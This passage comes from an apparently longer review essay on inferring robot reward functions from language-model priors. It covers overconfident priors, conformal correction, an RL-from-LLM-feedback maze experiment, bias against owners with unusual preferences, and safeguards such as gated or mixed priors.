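A regression weight should measure how the outcome changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. Much of the shared error in the regression problems arose because the models tended to include the effects of everything that usually changes with that feature. On one set of housing data, this mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error in the guesses, and changing the prompt didn't fix it.

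This could also affect rewards. In the original cup scene, if a language model's output reflects the general association, both distances would get a positive weight even if the owner cares only about the laptop. The language model was supposed to prevent this mistake. None of these studies tested relevance masks for it. Most of Zou and Liu's evidence also comes from the smaller Gemini model.

### The cost of overconfidence

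A wrong guess does less harm if it is marked as uncertain. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about populations, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each answer included a range that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Depending on the model and settings, only 9% to 44% of the ranges did. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning did not consistently help.

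A standard result that Zou and Liu use shows how overconfidence can turn a helpful guess into a harmful one. For a regression with uncorrelated features, a guess about a weight improves the estimate, compared with having no prior at all, as long as

n × (δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

Here n is the number of examples, δ (delta) is the error in the guess, τ (tau) is the model's stated uncertainty about the guess, and σ² (sigma squared) is the noise in the data. Suppose the noise is 1 and the guess is wrong by 0.5. If the stated uncertainty is 0.4, the left side is negative and the guess helps however many examples there are. If the model is more confident in the same guess and states an uncertainty of 0.1, the guess helps with up to four examples and hurts with five or more. With 20 examples, it makes the average squared error 3.5 times what it would be without the guess.

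Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them. They set aside 30% of the answers to calculate this correction. On the rest, the corrected ranges contained the true answer close to 95% of the time in most cases. Wider ranges are less informative, however. If a model's estimate is 50% with a range of 40% to 60%, and its past errors have been as large as two and a half times the width of its ranges, the corrected range is 0% to 100%.

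A robot in a new home has no such collection of known answers about its owner. Correcting only the prior may not be enough either, if the language model also does the updating. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' revised probabilities with those that Bayes' rule requires. Correcting only the priors made the mismatch worse, while correcting both the priors and the revised probabilities reduced it. This is another reason to leave the updating to ordinary software.

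### The mouse and the cheese

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tested whether a language model could correct an agent that was learning the wrong goal. The agent was a simulated mouse in a maze, and it learned from a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, not from demonstrations. In training, the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so the mouse could earn the reward by learning to go there. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere.

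1. The mouse trained with the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps.
2. GPT-4 Turbo received examples from 300 recorded runs, written out as text, and a request for ways in which the training might fail to carry over to other mazes. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the training did not separate the cheese from its location.
3. The researchers put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 runs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared 1,800 pairs of runs and chose the better run in each pair.
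4. A reward model learned from these choices. The mouse went back to the original mazes and finished its training with this model in place of the ordinary reward.

The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers told the model in the prompt that the mouse succeeded in training and might fail elsewhere. The published example answer lists eight possible problems, from moving walls to fake cheese, and the researchers, who already knew which one was real, picked it out.

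The comparisons in the third step also depended on the order in which the two runs were presented. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the second run in 56% of cases, the first in 43%, and neither in 1%, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. If the percentages cover both orders, the model must have contradicted itself on at least one pair in eight. Averaging turns such a contradiction into a tie, which removes the bias but gives the reward model no information about which run is better.

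In a separate check of 100 runs, GPT-4 Turbo was right 77% of the time about whether the mouse had reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and none that needed more than three moves. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do. That is encouraging, although a few lines of code could have checked the mouse's final position perfectly.

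The researchers repeated the training with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes. The new reward improved the mouse's test results at sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. At the larger sizes there was less to correct, because the mouse was already learning to look for the cheese with the ordinary reward. At size 1, where the cheese hardly moved, the new reward did not improve the results.

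GPT-4 Turbo's judgement doesn't explain the failure at size 1, since its rankings came from the same kind of mazes, with the cheese in random places. The reward model had learned to penalise running to an empty corner. But the mouse finished its training in mazes where the corner was never empty, so it never received the penalty. A better language model wouldn't have helped, because the mouse needed to train in at least some mazes where the two goals led to different behaviour.

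A robot that scores possible paths directly, without training a policy, avoids this problem. If the language model has picked the right reward, the robot can use it in a new scene without training there first.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its 77% accuracy and its order bias are weak evidence about current models. The later tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 used different tasks, so they are not replications of this experiment.

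### People with unusual wishes

A language model is trained on text by very many people, so its prediction of what a stranger wants tends towards what most people want. Earlier experiments showed signs of this. Untrained models treated every traveller as wanting the cheapest flight, and FLEX failed on personal or counterintuitive preferences.

Suppose 90% of owners want the robot to keep coffee away from the laptop, and 10% care only about keeping it away from people. The laptop and the person are on opposite sides of the route, and the robot knows nothing about its owner. The wrong path gives the owner a loss of 2, as before.

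| What the robot does | Cost to a typical owner | Cost to an unusual owner | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the laptop | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Picks a path at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks, if a question costs 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With so little information, assuming the typical preference is a sensible default. On average it does much better than picking at random, and here it even beats asking. But it is wrong every time for the unusual owners, and all of the loss falls on them. An engineer who looks only at the average would conclude that the robot shouldn't ask, although a question would leave each unusual owner 1.7 better off. Choi and colleagues similarly warn that good average predictions in their own results can hide poor ones for groups that are rare in the data.

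Most of the robot studies can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the preferences and mostly chose sensible ones. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, come closer because they tested GPT-3 on users with conflicting aims. GPT-3 read a user's examples or description and judged whether an agent's behaviour was what the user wanted. Its answer served as the agent's reward.

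In one task, the agent had to accept or reject a proposed split of some money, and a rejection left both sides with nothing. One simulated user rejected any share below 30%, and another any share below 60%. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 classified the splits about as accurately as an ordinary classifier. With one example and a short explanation of the user's choice, GPT-3 remained accurate while the classifier got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy dropped by an average of about 32%, so the explanation had compensated for the missing examples.

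Familiar patterns can also mislead a language model. In one task, GPT-3 had to find the outcomes of well-known games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, that met a given standard, for example equal payoffs for both players. When the researchers attached the payoffs to different moves, accuracy fell for most of the standards, even though the prompt contained all the numbers. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had learned the usual payoffs from its training text. A language model might make similar mistakes about an owner whose wishes contradict the usual pattern.

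Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a negotiating style, such as stubborn or polite, and explain three examples of it. The participants then rated how well agents matched their chosen style, giving an average of 3.72 out of 5 to agents trained on GPT-3's labels and 1.56 to agents trained on the reversed labels. This shows that GPT-3 could tell a style from its opposite, which is easier than telling an unusual person's wishes from a typical person's.

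### Which safeguards work?

The simplest protection is to limit the weight given to the language model's opinion, as soft masking does. Zou and Liu compared two ways of doing this on 18 regression problems they chose by a fixed rule. With 20 examples, Gemini's guesses clearly helped on six problems (by 1.7% to 7.4%), made little difference on eight, and did harm on four (by 8.8% to 57%).

The first safeguard was a gate that either used the guesses or discarded them, depending on how far they were from a rough estimate based on the data. It rejected the guesses every time on two of the four harmful problems but let them through on the other two. The second was a mixture of the language model's prior and a neutral one, weighted by how well each explained the data. Compared with always making the better choice, the gate's extra error reached 13.9%, while the mixture's never exceeded 7.5%. A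 mixture doesn't require an all-or-nothing decision on very little evidence, so it might suit rewards too.

The right weight also depends on the topic. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fitted models of people's preferences about moral dilemmas and films, and found that the best weight for the prior differed between the two topics. It recommends a pilot with a sample of about 50 for each new topic. A manufacturer could run such a pilot before selling a robot, but the resulting weight would again suit the average customer.

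Another check is to hold back a demonstration and see whether the chosen reward predicts it. The laptop reward and the person reward would both pass this check if the demonstration came from the original cup scene. Only a demonstration with the laptop and the person on opposite sides could expose the wrong reward. Holding back demonstrations at random from one kitchen may therefore test very little. Zou and Liu note a related weakness in their own safeguards, which rely on a biased prior if the data have the same bias.

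The language model could also decline questions it can't answer well. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, several models declined some questions or requested clarification, which sometimes helped. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions, and its typical error on the others was 15.9%. With long reasoning, it answered every question, and its typical error was 20.9%. The questions it had skipped seem to have been harder. But Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a quarter of the questions and still had a typical error of about 90% on the rest, so the fact that a model answers is weak evidence that its answer is good.

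The most direct way to handle a person's unusual wishes is to ask about them, provided the robot recognises that it should. If the model's own confidence determines when to ask, an overconfident model will make the robot ask too rarely. This is a good reason to start with equal probabilities, as APRICOT does.
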